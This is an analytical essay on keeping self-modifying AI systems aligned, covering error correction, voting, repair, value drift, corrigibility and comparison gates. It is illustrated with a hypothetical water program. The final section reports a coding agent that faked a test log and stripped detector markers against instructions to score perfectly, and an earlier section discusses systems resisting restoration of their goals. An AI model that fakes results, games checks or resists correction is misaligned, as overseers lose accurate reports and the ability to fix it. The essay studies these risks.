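With an ε of 0.1%, the chance of reading the memory correctly is 57% after a thousand passes and almost exactly 50% after five thousand.

The remedy is to keep several copies and take a vote. If each of three copies is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. With p at 10⁻³, a vote among three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a vote among five about once in 100 million.

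How often the copies vote matters a great deal. Suppose the town runs three copies of the water program, and each rewrites itself separately, with a 0.1% risk of losing its original goals at each rewrite. After a thousand rewrites, each copy has a 37% chance of still having its original goals, but the chance that at least two of the three do is only 31%, so the town would have been better off with one program. If the engineers instead compare the three copies' goals after every rewrite, and replace any outvoted program with a copy of one of the others, the vote fails only if two programs lose their goals at the same rewrite. The chance of this happening in a thousand rewrites is only 0.3%.

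Von Neumann called a component that does this a restoring organ. He also allowed for errors in the component that takes the vote. If it fails with probability ε, and each of its three independent inputs is wrong with probability at most η, its output is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η². Over many rounds of voting, the error probability settles close to ε if ε is small. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error probability approaches one-half, as it did for the single memory.

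Simple triplication was impractical for long calculations, because each further step in the chain tripled the number of parts. A chain of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. Von Neumann therefore proposed sending every signal along a bundle of parallel lines, and reading it as "yes" if at least 93% of the lines were active and "no" if at most 7% were. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from parts that failed once in 200 operations. With 14,000 lines per bundle, it would run for about eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more lines would make it about 1,600 times more reliable.

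These results assume that errors occur independently on each line. Von Neumann warned that a machine with feedback could "remember" its mistakes and repeat them. For example, a memory that fires at every second moment will keep the wrong rhythm after a single error, until another error happens to correct it. If each line in a bundle feeds only into itself, the bundle is a collection of such memories, each as fragile as one alone. He solved this by shuffling the lines between rounds so that a faulty line would be grouped with different lines each time. He also called his assumption of a constant error rate unrealistic, since a real part's error rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings.

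### Errors that all the voters share

Suppose again that each voter has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but that 1% of these errors affect all the voters at once. The chance of a shared error is then 10⁻⁵ at each step, and adding voters does not reduce it.

| Voters | Error per step, all independent | Chance of a million steps without error | Error per step, 1% shared | Chance of a million steps without error |
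|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | effectively zero | 10⁻³ | effectively zero |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0002% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0045% |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 99.997% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0045% |

The last column assumes that each step has its own chance of a shared error. If one fault affected every voter at every step, its probability would count only once, as in the earlier common-cause calculation.

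Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared errors by having separate teams write the same program. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this approach. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on the same million inputs.

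The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. Some pairs exceeded chance by an even larger factor. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, while chance would have produced about two shared failures.

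The students had not copied from each other. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is valid in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, thorough testing would improve the average program but raise the proportion of faults that are shared.

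Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents based on 23 language models, which wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, although a developer would have had to run the tests to identify them. If the programs had failed independently, a trio would have failed less than once on average, so shared errors removed most of the theoretical benefit of voting.

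Using different programming languages hardly reduced the overlap in failures. *Reliability via N-version programming?* reports that at least two Pascal programs failed together on 426 of the 429 difficult inputs, and the figure was 424 each for Python and Rust. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Knight and Leveson, who wrote that specification, thought that none of the common faults in their own experiment came from ambiguity in it. A clearer specification would help if Ron and colleagues are right, but it would do little about mistakes caused by the difficulty of the problem.

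Both problems could affect a panel of AI reviewers that votes on rewrites of the water program. Suppose every reviewer has the same records, which show that pumping-station pressure has closely tracked the household meters. They might all approve the switch to pump pressure, in which case fifty reviewers would be no better than five. A reviewer who asked what plans the new score would reward might object, because that question doesn't depend on the records.

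Voting also doesn't remove the need for enormous numbers of tests, because the rule of three applies to a panel just as it does to a single system. Multiplying the reviewers' separate error rates requires far fewer tests, but it assumes that their errors are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify this assumption when the required reliability is extremely high.

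### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting system that got language models through a very long task without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, a model working through the whole puzzle alone usually managed five or six disks before its success rate collapsed.

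The system, called MAKER, makes at least three separate calls to a model for each move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. MAKER collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

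1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99.9%, a lead of two votes leaves an error rate of about one in a million per step, and a lead of three about one in a billion. The chance of solving the whole puzzle is 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, with k set to three, and it solved the puzzle without error. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 positions never failed at the same one, but errors in the full run were not completely independent. When the system accepted very long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding both kinds of answer removed many of these double errors, though one move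 still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

Several features of the task made errors easy to detect. The strategy allows only one correct move from each position, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. The answers are short and follow a fixed format, so a program can compare them exactly. When the model made errors, it also tended to write at length or break the format. The experimenters knew the correct answer at every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance and choose k accordingly.

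Rewrites of an AI system have few of these features. Two equally good demand forecasts for the water program might share no code, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake. Reviewers could instead vote yes or no on whether a proposed rewrite preserves the program's goals. But voting helps only if each reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong about the particular case. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of judging a rewrite correctly, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the panel's chance to 23%. The switch to pump pressure may well be such a case, because all the obvious evidence favoured it.

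Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well models carry out a plan, not how well they think of one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where agents also vote on how to divide up the problem. The model and the voting rule stayed the same throughout the million moves, whereas a self-modifying system might change both.

Splitting a task into separate steps can also hide an error that has already happened. *LEAD* (2026) studies two puzzles, Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and distinguishes between choosing a wrong move and recording the resulting position incorrectly. Showing a model only the current position prevents a long history from confusing it, but also leaves it unable to check the position against that history. If a wrong position goes undetected, the next call treats it as correct. Similarly, version 3 of the water program started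 from version 2's score, with nothing to indicate that the score might be wrong.

### Repair after a failure

Voting is meant to stop an error before it takes effect, while repair corrects a failure afterwards. With repair, a system may work for most of its life even if it fails many times.

Suppose that a working system fails with probability p at each step, and that a failed one recovers with probability r. Let f be the share of steps that the system spends in a failed state over the long run. Failures and recoveries must balance, so

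(1 − f) × p = f × r, which gives f = p/(p + r).

With p at 0.1% and r at 10%, f is about 1%. Over a million steps the system will fail about 990 times, so its lifetime reliability is effectively zero. But at a random step, it has about a 99% chance of working correctly.

Whether this is good enough depends on what a failed version does during a failure, which lasts ten steps on average. The town can reopen the valves if the water program leaves two districts dry for ten rewrites, but restoring the program can't undo the harm if a failure kills people.

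The model also assumes that repair is always available. Suppose instead that a fraction k of failures also disables the repair process. The first such failure is permanent, and the chance of avoiding one for N steps is roughly

exp(−pkN).

If p is 10⁻³ and only 1% of failures disable repair (k = 0.01), then pkN is 10 after a million steps, and the chance of survival is about exp(−10), or 0.0045%. A system with no repair and a per-step risk of 10⁻⁵ would have the same chance. Faster repair barely helps, since r doesn't appear in the formula. For a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, k would have to be about one in 100,000.

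Hardware faults don't resist repair, so a designer can often keep k very low. A change of goals may be different because, by Omohundro's argument, a system with altered goals has reason to prevent anyone from restoring the old ones. If it is capable enough to succeed, k could be close to 1, and repair would add almost nothing.

A failure can also disable repair by accident. The water program's second rewrite stopped it from reading the household meters. If the town's engineers relied on the program's reports, the rewrite that changed its goal also removed the evidence that intervention was needed. Reading the meters separately would keep k much lower.

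The arrangements for repair also need upkeep. Gács (1986) observes that information stored during a computation decays and therefore needs active maintenance. Similarly, backups can become unreadable, and the people who know how to restore them can retire. If repair had a one in 100,000 chance at each step of stopping working unnoticed, the danger would be about the same as in the example where 1% of failures disabled repair.

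### Preserving a goal exactly

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. Their argument relies heavily on digital error correction. They also expect that institutions run by such AI could pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

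The storage part of this argument is strong. Suppose a system keeps its goals in a one-megabyte file, stores five copies, and compares them every day, correcting any differences by majority vote. If each bit in each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, the chance that the majority is ever wrong about any bit in a million years is about 3%. With seven copies it is about one in ten million. Fires, wars and software bugs can damage several copies at once, but keeping the copies in different places and on different systems reduces that danger.

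However, this kind of error correction protects only against unintended changes, and a self-modification is intended. When the water program proposes a new demand forecast, comparing copies of the goal file can confirm that the file is intact, but not that the program will still serve the goal once it uses the forecast. Rejecting every difference between versions would avoid this risk, but it would also prevent any self-improvement.

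A redesigned system may also interpret the same file differently. In a neural network, a goal might be a long list of numbers whose meaning depends entirely on how the rest of the network responds to them. A successor with a different internal structure could copy every number correctly and still pursue a different goal, much as a computer can display an intact document as nonsense if it uses the wrong character set.

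One way round this is to preserve the whole original system. The engineers could keep version 1 of the water program switched off, and run it whenever they needed it to judge a proposed successor. This would preserve both the goal and the system's way of interpreting it. But version 1 might not understand a much more capable successor, or might have to judge situations that its builders never considered. Consulting a thousand copies wouldn't help, because they would all make the same mistakes.

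*Increasingly bizarre typos?* is more optimistic about error correction in thought. It cites results like von Neumann's, which show that once components are reliable enough, moderate extra work makes errors extremely rare. The post predicts that an AI which designed itself would exploit this and make practically no errors when it wanted to avoid them. It accepts that defining an error in general is as hard as formally specifying an AI, but argues that recognising a mistake in a thought is often much easier than having the thought. This is plausible for a calculation or a piece of code with a clear purpose, but less so for a change of goals, because the version doing the checking might already have the wrong goals.

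### Mistakes in the code that does the checking

In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein distinguished between mistakes that a system can recover from and mistakes in the code that checks its future rewrites. An AI might reasonably use an image-processing method that has worked well in practice, even if nobody can fully explain why. If it mistakes a shadow for a leaking pipe, the town wastes a repair crew's morning and a later version can correct the method. Fallenstein thought this standard would probably be too casual for the code that decides whether later versions keep the original goals. In the repair model, a fault in image processing rarely disables repair, but a fault in the checking code often does. Designers could therefore be most careful with the checking code, as long as no other rewrite can affect it indirectly.

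Critics of error correction as a safeguard for AI also point out that each layer of a computer system has its own kinds of errors. Spare copies can correct a flipped bit in memory, and checksums can reveal a damaged message on a network. Neither will stop a malicious program that arrives intact, so engineers added virus scanners. But a virus scanner won't find a trained neural network's hidden response to some rare input. Correcting errors at one layer therefore doesn't show that the layer above is free of them. At the lowest layer, any difference from the original is an error. A new version of an AI is supposed to differ from the old one, however, so somebody has to decide which differences count as errors.

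Some of these critics also argue that adequate correction is impossible, because no system can track all the effects that its own components have on the world. This seems too strong, because a checker can sometimes rule out a particular kind of failure without predicting everything a program will do. Amin's gate, for example, can accept a proof that old programs will still give the same results instead of running them all. But the critics are right that the reliability of computer memory is very little evidence of the reliability of goals.

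One participant in an online debate about this problem suggested dividing control among several AI systems instead of trying to make one perfectly reliable. If one went wrong, the others could contain it, much as a democracy can survive an irrational citizen more easily than a dictatorship can an irrational dictator. Someone replied that a failing system might take over some of the others, and their failures would then no longer be independent. The arrangement could still reduce the risk if the systems had different designs and could not easily alter one another. Copies of one version would be a poor choice because they would all start with the same faults.

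## Gradual drift in values and forces that counter it

The formula for lifetime reliability does not capture the water program's slow shift toward cost, because the weight on cost doubles over seventy rewrites without any single rewrite failing. To study this kind of *drift*, we need a measure of how far the values have moved.

### How small errors add up

Let x(t) be the difference between the values of version t and the intended values on some scale, such as the weight on cost. A positive x means too much weight and a negative x means too little. A simple model of one rewrite is

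x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + b + noise.

The number a is the fraction of the old error that carries over to the next version. The bias b shifts the error in the same direction at every rewrite. The noise is a new random error at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

If a is 1, the next version inherits the whole error. Starting from zero, the bias adds up to bn after n steps. The random errors partly cancel, so their typical total, or spread, is σ√n. Suppose each rewrite of the water program is equally likely to raise the weight on cost by 1% or undo a rise of that size. After seventy rewrites, the weight has typically changed by 8% or 9%. A typical change takes about 4,900 rewrites to reach a factor of two.

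Over enough rewrites, even a tiny bias outweighs the noise. With a σ of 10⁻³ and a b of 10⁻⁶, the bias in one rewrite is a thousand times smaller than the noise. After a million rewrites, the bias and the noise each contribute 1, and after 100 million the bias contributes 100 and the noise only 10. Testers who examined individual rewrites would be unlikely to notice such a bias.

Suppose the town regards any distance above 1 as misaligned. With a σ of 10⁻³ and no bias, the millionth version has a 32% chance of being misaligned, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one version along the way was misaligned. The difference matters if a misaligned version can do permanent harm before later versions drift back within the limit.

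If a is below 1, something removes part of the old error at each step. The error then levels off where the amount removed equals the amount added. For the average m, this means m = am + b, and for the variance V, it means V = a²V + σ². Solving these gives

average error = b/(1 − a), and spread = σ/√(1 − a²).

With a at 0.99, the spread settles at about 0.007 and stays there however many steps follow. An old error shrinks by half in 69 steps. Even a much weaker pull makes a large difference over a million steps:

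| a | Error from a bias of 10⁻⁶ | Spread from noise of 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

If a is above 1, each error makes the next one larger. This could happen if a version that cares less about supply is also less careful about supply when it judges the next rewrite. With a at 1.001, an initial error grows by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 steps. Even with no initial error, the spread after 10,000 steps would be about 490, compared with 0.1 if a were exactly 1.

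Researchers already use similar equations for AI agents. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), drift grows at a rate α, enforced rules pull it back at a rate γ, and average drift settles at α/γ. The paper recommends making γ larger than α, which keeps average drift below 1. But drift levels off for any γ above zero, so this advice makes sense only if 1 is the maximum acceptable drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) applies a related equation to long chatbot conversations, which differ from self-modification because the chatbot's weights don't change between turns.

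### What a single distance leaves out

Real values differ in many ways at once, and a pull may act on some differences but not others. If a is 0.99 for the weight on cost but 1.001 for the program's willingness to deceive the engineers, the second number determines the outcome. Both numbers may also change as the system becomes more capable.

Someone also has to decide how to measure x. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combines four kinds of change in a model's answers into one index, weighting meaning at 0.38, statistical distribution at 0.29, structure at 0.21 and vocabulary at 0.12. An index like this could miss a change of goals, such as the water program's switch to pump pressure, if it had not yet affected the answers.

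The model has a further ambiguity. If we write x* for the settled average, b/(1 − a), the equation becomes

x(t + 1) − x* = a·(x(t) − x*) + noise.

A pull toward the intended values combined with a steady bias therefore has the same effect as an unbiased pull toward the wrong values. With a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the system settles around a distance of 1 from the intended values and returns there after every disturbance. Evidence that values have stopped changing therefore doesn't show that they match the intended ones.

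### A system that wants to be corrected

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2017) calls a system corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. In *Corrigibility*, he argues that such a system lies in a *basin of attraction*, a region of possible values from which later changes tend to bring it back toward the same point.

An ordinary goal-seeking system builds successors that share its own preferences, so it passes on any errors in them. A corrigible system wants successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows the overseer would want a better approximation, so it has a reason to correct its own errors. In the drift model, *a* is about 1 for the ordinary system and below 1 for the corrigible one.

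After the switch to pump pressure, a corrigible version 2 of the water program would tell the engineers that it had stopped reading the household meters, because it would expect them to care whether its score still tracked water in people's homes. It could do this without knowing exactly how the town weighs cost against supply.

Christiano compares the usual view of self-modification to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. He thinks a corrigible system is more like a walker at the bottom of a ravine, where the sides slope back down to the path. Builders would then only need to make the initial system close enough to corrigible to start in the ravine.

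A system might accept correction only because doing so serves its own long-term goals. Christiano argues that even a slight difference between those goals and the overseer's could then make the two opponents. He prefers a system that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct the system. Omohundro had argued that systems protect their goals, and he treated systems with preferences about their own utility function as an unusual exception. Christiano expects such preferences to be typical of powerful AI.

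His case depends on some preferences being easy to predict. A system can predict that people object to being deceived, or that they want a machine to stop when they press the off button, without a precise model of human values. He expects such predictions to improve as systems become more capable. But he sets aside the possibility that a learned predictor fails in unfamiliar situations, and accepts that learned corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against this.

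Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, makes the related proposal of giving an AI corrigibility as its only goal. Because corrigibility does not lead a system to protect that goal from modification, Harms expected an almost-corrigible system to help its creators make it fully corrigible. Much of the correction then depends on people, so it is only as good as their ability to find what is wrong.

### How a system can leave the basin

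A basin has an edge, beyond which the pull stops or leads elsewhere. The chance of escape depends heavily on how far that edge is from the centre. With a = 0.99 and normally distributed noise, a system has roughly a one in a million chance of escaping during a million steps if the edge is seven times the spread from the centre. If the edge is only four times the spread away, the system will almost certainly escape in that time.

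Large disturbances can carry a system out of a wide basin too. If the edge is at a distance of 1, which is about 140 times the spread when σ is 10⁻³, ordinary noise will almost never get the system that far. But suppose each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of being a redesign that moves the system's values past the edge in a single jump. The chance of staying inside for a million steps is then 37%, and a stronger pull doesn't help because it has no time to act. The bound on large drift in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* doesn't cover this case because it assumes noise without sudden jumps.

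The strength of the pull does matter for moderate disturbances that come close together. With a at 0.99, two jumps of 0.6 in the same direction push the system past the edge if they are twenty steps apart, but at two hundred steps apart, the first has mostly faded before the second arrives.

A wide basin therefore protects against gradual drift but not against sudden failure. The earlier formula applies again, with ε as the chance of a sudden jump out of the basin. Christiano similarly writes that the basin lets us treat failures as discrete events. He accepts that some seemingly small changes would still push a system off course, and he proposes designing systems so that their likely successors avoid those changes.

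Leaving the basin is like a failure that prevents its own repair. Engineers can fix almost any mistake in a space probe's software by radio, except one that stops the probe from receiving signals.

It is also hard to tell how close a system is to being fully corrigible. One critic imagines a system that always does what its supervisor wants, except that it refuses to cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception would hardly ever affect its behaviour, so the system might seem 99.9% corrigible. But it has a reason to resist attempts to remove the exception, so it may not be in the basin of attraction around corrigibility at all.

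The same critic doubts that even a fully corrigible system would stay that way as it learned. It might come to care about its supervisor's best friend, because the supervisor does, and then resolve to disobey if the supervisor ever tried to hurt that friend. Nobody chose this change, and the system couldn't foresee it before having the thoughts that produced it. The critic argues that with so many possible changes, the system would probably miss some.

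A defender of the basin replied that a long list of possible failures doesn't make failure likely if one argument covers them all. An intelligent system that understands what would make it incorrigible can avoid those things, much as people live among breakable glasses without breaking most of them. This is a good answer for changes that a system chooses and understands, but a much weaker one for side effects of learning, which the system discovers only after its values have shifted.

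### Errors that correction cannot reach

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) accepts that engineers and a cooperative AI would fix many errors together. But Gillen argues that they would soon fix all the errors they could see, and would then have nothing to guide them while the most important errors remained.

Gillen compares the task to building a cargo ship that engineers can test only on a lake. They can easily find leaks and poor handling there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they also need a theory of waves, rust and stress. The equivalent of the storm for an AI comes after it has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about what it wants. That much reflection might undo a habit that made it obedient in tests.

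Training makes this worse, because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but its cause may remain, and the engineers have lost the evidence of it. In the drift model, *a* might be 0.99 for errors that show up in tests and 1 for those that don't. After a million steps with a σ of 10⁻³, the errors that show up in tests would have a spread of 0.007, while the hidden errors would have a spread of 1.

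Several readers disagreed. One suggested a middle ground in which the AI notices a problem as it enters unfamiliar conditions and reports it while it still wants to. Gillen agreed that this could happen but expected most such changes to be too quick, since people who realise a habit works against them often reject it at once. The reader answered that people take a long time to change habits, and that religious people often lose their faith in stages. Gillen accepted loss of faith as a decent analogy, but thought a self-modifying AI would have more ways to change quickly than a person does.

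Another reader argued that a system that is uncertain about human values and updates on evidence never becomes impossible to correct, because strong enough evidence of a mistake would make it consider new explanations. Gillen replied that such a system stops deferring once it believes it has learned what people want, and that corrigibility was supposed to hold even if the designers had made a mistake about its goals. The reader's argument covers errors of belief, but not a system that understands people perfectly and was built to want something slightly different.

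Gillen grants that better tools for inspecting AI systems would improve the odds, but considers the present approach "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen reached that estimate by imagining design flaws that would pass every available test, and admits that this method can mislead in either direction. The argument gives good reason to expect some hidden errors. But to be nearly certain of failure, one must also show that at least one of these errors would be catastrophic and that nobody would notice it in time, which is much harder to establish by imagination.

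### A pull toward values nobody intended

Perfect corrigibility could still lead to bad values if the overseer's values are distorted. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, gives examples of people who put too much weight on a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or reward others for moral certainty. As an AI moved closer to such people's preferences, it would also pick up their mistakes.

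Dai argues that we can conclude corrigibility is safe only if there is a second basin, around the values people ought to have, that corrects the overseer as well. But if that basin exists and is wide, an AI that tried to learn human values directly might also reach the right values, and corrigibility would lose some of its claimed advantage. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that outside simple cases, strong corrigibility requires an AI to work out human values anyway, and that this becomes more important as the AI's decisions become more powerful and long-lasting.

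A commenter replied to Dai that the basin is probably thick in some directions and thin in others. If people and AI systems reason about values carefully enough, they may remove mistakes faster than they add new ones, because good principles of reasoning help expose bad ones. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful, given that by a generous estimate three people were working full-time on the relevant philosophy. Another commenter thought corrigibility would at least avoid making wrong values permanent. Dai wasn't convinced, because an overseer who dislikes counterarguments could still make wrong values permanent.

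The AI would also influence the people who correct it. Over several generations, people and AI might take steps that everyone approves of at the time and still end up with a society that people today would hate. There might be several stable outcomes of this kind, and early accidents might determine which one occurs.

Competition can also shift the values of a population of AI systems away from alignment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which alignment is a competitive disadvantage. If people stop controlling which systems reproduce, and don't favour the aligned ones in other ways, the least aligned type present eventually dominates. For example, if one system in a thousand were unaligned and its type multiplied 1% faster than the rest each generation, that type would become the majority after about 700 generations, even if every system copied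 its own values perfectly. In the paper's model, people can prevent this by continuing to direct benefits to aligned systems.

Where values settle may also depend on the system. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, and the values in the final prompts clustered by model. This is consistent with each model being drawn toward its own set of values, which may differ from those its developers intended.

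### Goertzel's fixed-point argument

A system might also try to slow its own drift. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes a metagoal, meaning a goal about the system's other goals. It requires each change of goals to be smaller than the last by a fixed factor. If G(t) is the set of goals at time t, N is a short interval and d measures the distance between two sets of goals, the rule is

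d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c·d(G(t), G(t − N)), with c below 1.

If each change to the goals is at most c times the size of the one before, with c less than 1, then the total change is limited. A first change of size D leads to a total of at most D + cD + c²D + …, which equals D/(1 − c). For example, if D is 0.01 and c is 0.9, the goals can move at most 0.1 in total.

Goertzel doesn't expect real systems to follow the rule so neatly, because their surroundings keep disturbing them. He therefore works with a probability distribution over the system's possible states and applies the contraction mapping theorem. Suppose a rule F shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c below 1. Then, in a suitable space, F has exactly one fixed point, and applying F repeatedly leads there from any starting point. The drift model without noise is an example, with F(x)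 = ax + b and a fixed point at b/(1 − a). Goertzel argues that the metagoal makes self-modification a contraction on average, so the system settles into a stable pattern with small fluctuations.

The step from the metagoal to the theorem is doubtful. The metagoal concerns successive goals of one system, but the theorem requires any two systems to become more alike. A water program and a paperclip maker could both obey the metagoal by hardly changing their goals, without ever becoming alike. If self-modification brought all systems together, their original goals would make no difference to where they ended up, which is hard to reconcile with preserving those goals.

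Goertzel compares the system to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring that is kept moving by random knocks. But the metagoal supplies only the damping. It has no equivalent of the spring, so nothing pulls the goals back to where they started. Suppose each change of goals is 0.9 times the previous change plus fresh noise of 10⁻³. A typical change is only about 0.002, but after a million steps the goals have typically moved about 10.

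His paper presents the argument as a heuristic and lists ways it could fail. Rare extreme events could outweigh the usual contraction, the distance d could ignore a difference that matters, there could be several points of attraction, or later self-modifications could weaken the metagoal. In a more flexible version, the system may also change the metagoal and the distance measure, provided that those changes shrink too. A system that had stopped counting the outlying districts could then cut off their water and measure no change in its goals.

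Another version lets goals keep changing but limits each change to a size k, so they can still move by up to kN over N steps. Goertzel supports it with Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a continuous rule on a suitable set has a fixed point, but not that a system will approach it. When a disc rotates, for example, its centre is a fixed point, but every other point circles the centre without getting closer. Goertzel adds that the system would search for changes that make it more stable, so the conclusion depends on how well that search works.

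He had sketched a less formal argument in 2020. It starts with a goal to achieve some good end, improve the goal itself in keeping with its spirit, and then fulfil the improved version. This produces a series of goals, and he defined a limit for the series using a form of set theory that allows sets to contain themselves. He thought it plausible that the series approaches this limit under one measure of distance, so later goals would hardly differ from one another.

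He illustrated this with the Koch snowflake, a fractal made by adding ever smaller triangles to the sides of a triangle. The first round adds a third of the original area, and each later round adds four-ninths as much as the one before. After a hundred rounds the shape has practically stopped changing, but its area is 60% larger than the original and it no longer looks like a triangle.

Goertzel drew the same conclusion about AI. He thought a very advanced system late in the series might approximately preserve its goals, but he knew of no reason to believe that a system starting with goals like ours would keep them from changing radically as it improved itself. So even if the argument works, it gives us more reason to expect later versions to keep their own goals than to expect them to keep ours.

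### Comparing with the original or the latest version

How much drift a gate allows depends on which version it compares each rewrite with. Suppose the water program's gate allows the weight on cost to differ by up to 5%, and each rewrite raises the weight by 1%. If the gate compares each rewrite with the previous version, it will accept all of them. If it compares each rewrite with version 0, it will accept four and reject the fifth, which would bring the total increase to 5.1%.

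Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, illustrates the same problem with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him a murderer, but he might accept a million dollars to take one that made him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he could give the money to charity. He might plan to stop after five pills. But by then he is slightly less pacifist, and a few more pills don't seem so bad to him. If every version of Gandhi is willing to become 5% worse, he eventually becomes a murderer.

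Alexander's remedy is for the original Gandhi to set a limit that later versions can't easily move. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. For the water program, the engineers could keep version 0's standard outside the program's control.

A fixed reference also stops measurement errors from adding up. Suppose a carpenter makes ten thousand copies of a stick, with a random error of 0.1 millimetres in each cut. If each stick is copied from the one before, the last will typically be wrong by about 10 millimetres, compared with about 0.1 millimetres if every stick is copied from the original.

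However, comparison with the original also preserves its mistakes. If version 0 undervalues water for hospitals, a strict gate will reject a rewrite that fixes this. The old standard also may not suit a much more capable system, as with keeping version 1 to judge its successors.

The commenter who replied to Dai suggested using a different reference, namely what people would value if they had done more philosophy. Every version would aim at this same target, because improving on the latest guess each time would produce a random walk. This approach would avoid preserving the original's mistakes, but nobody can measure how far a version is from the target, so a gate can't enforce it directly.

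A compromise is to update the reference occasionally, after people have reviewed the change. Suppose a gate allows each version to differ from its reference by at most 0.05. Over a million steps, comparing each version with the previous one permits a total movement of up to 50,000, while comparing it with the original permits at most 0.05. Replacing the reference every 100,000 steps permits at most 0.5 and requires only nine human reviews.

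## What experiments on self-modifying and repeatedly retrained systems found

In the drift model, errors can grow, level off or fade, depending on parameters that must be measured. Researchers have begun to run relevant experiments, but most cover no more than about 200 steps, and in many of them the language model inside the system never changes, even though it probably holds most of the system's values.

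### Agents that edit their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with benchmark tests. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus code that lets it edit files and run commands. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent changes its own code in response to a record of its failures. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

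After 80 modifications, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model's weights and the rules for running the archive stayed fixed. The modifications formed a branching tree, so no agent was the product of 80 successive rewrites. Zhang and colleagues measured coding ability but not alignment. They monitored the changes and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

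*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, by the system's developers at Sakana AI, describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it never ran. The log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent proceeded as if its changes had worked. The developers asked the system to fix this behavior and scored it with a detector that relied on special markers in the agent's output. Some modifications addressed the problem, but others removed the markers against explicit instructions, and one of these got a perfect score. The developers caught it because the archive records every change, but a gate that approved modifications based on the detector's score would have accepted it.

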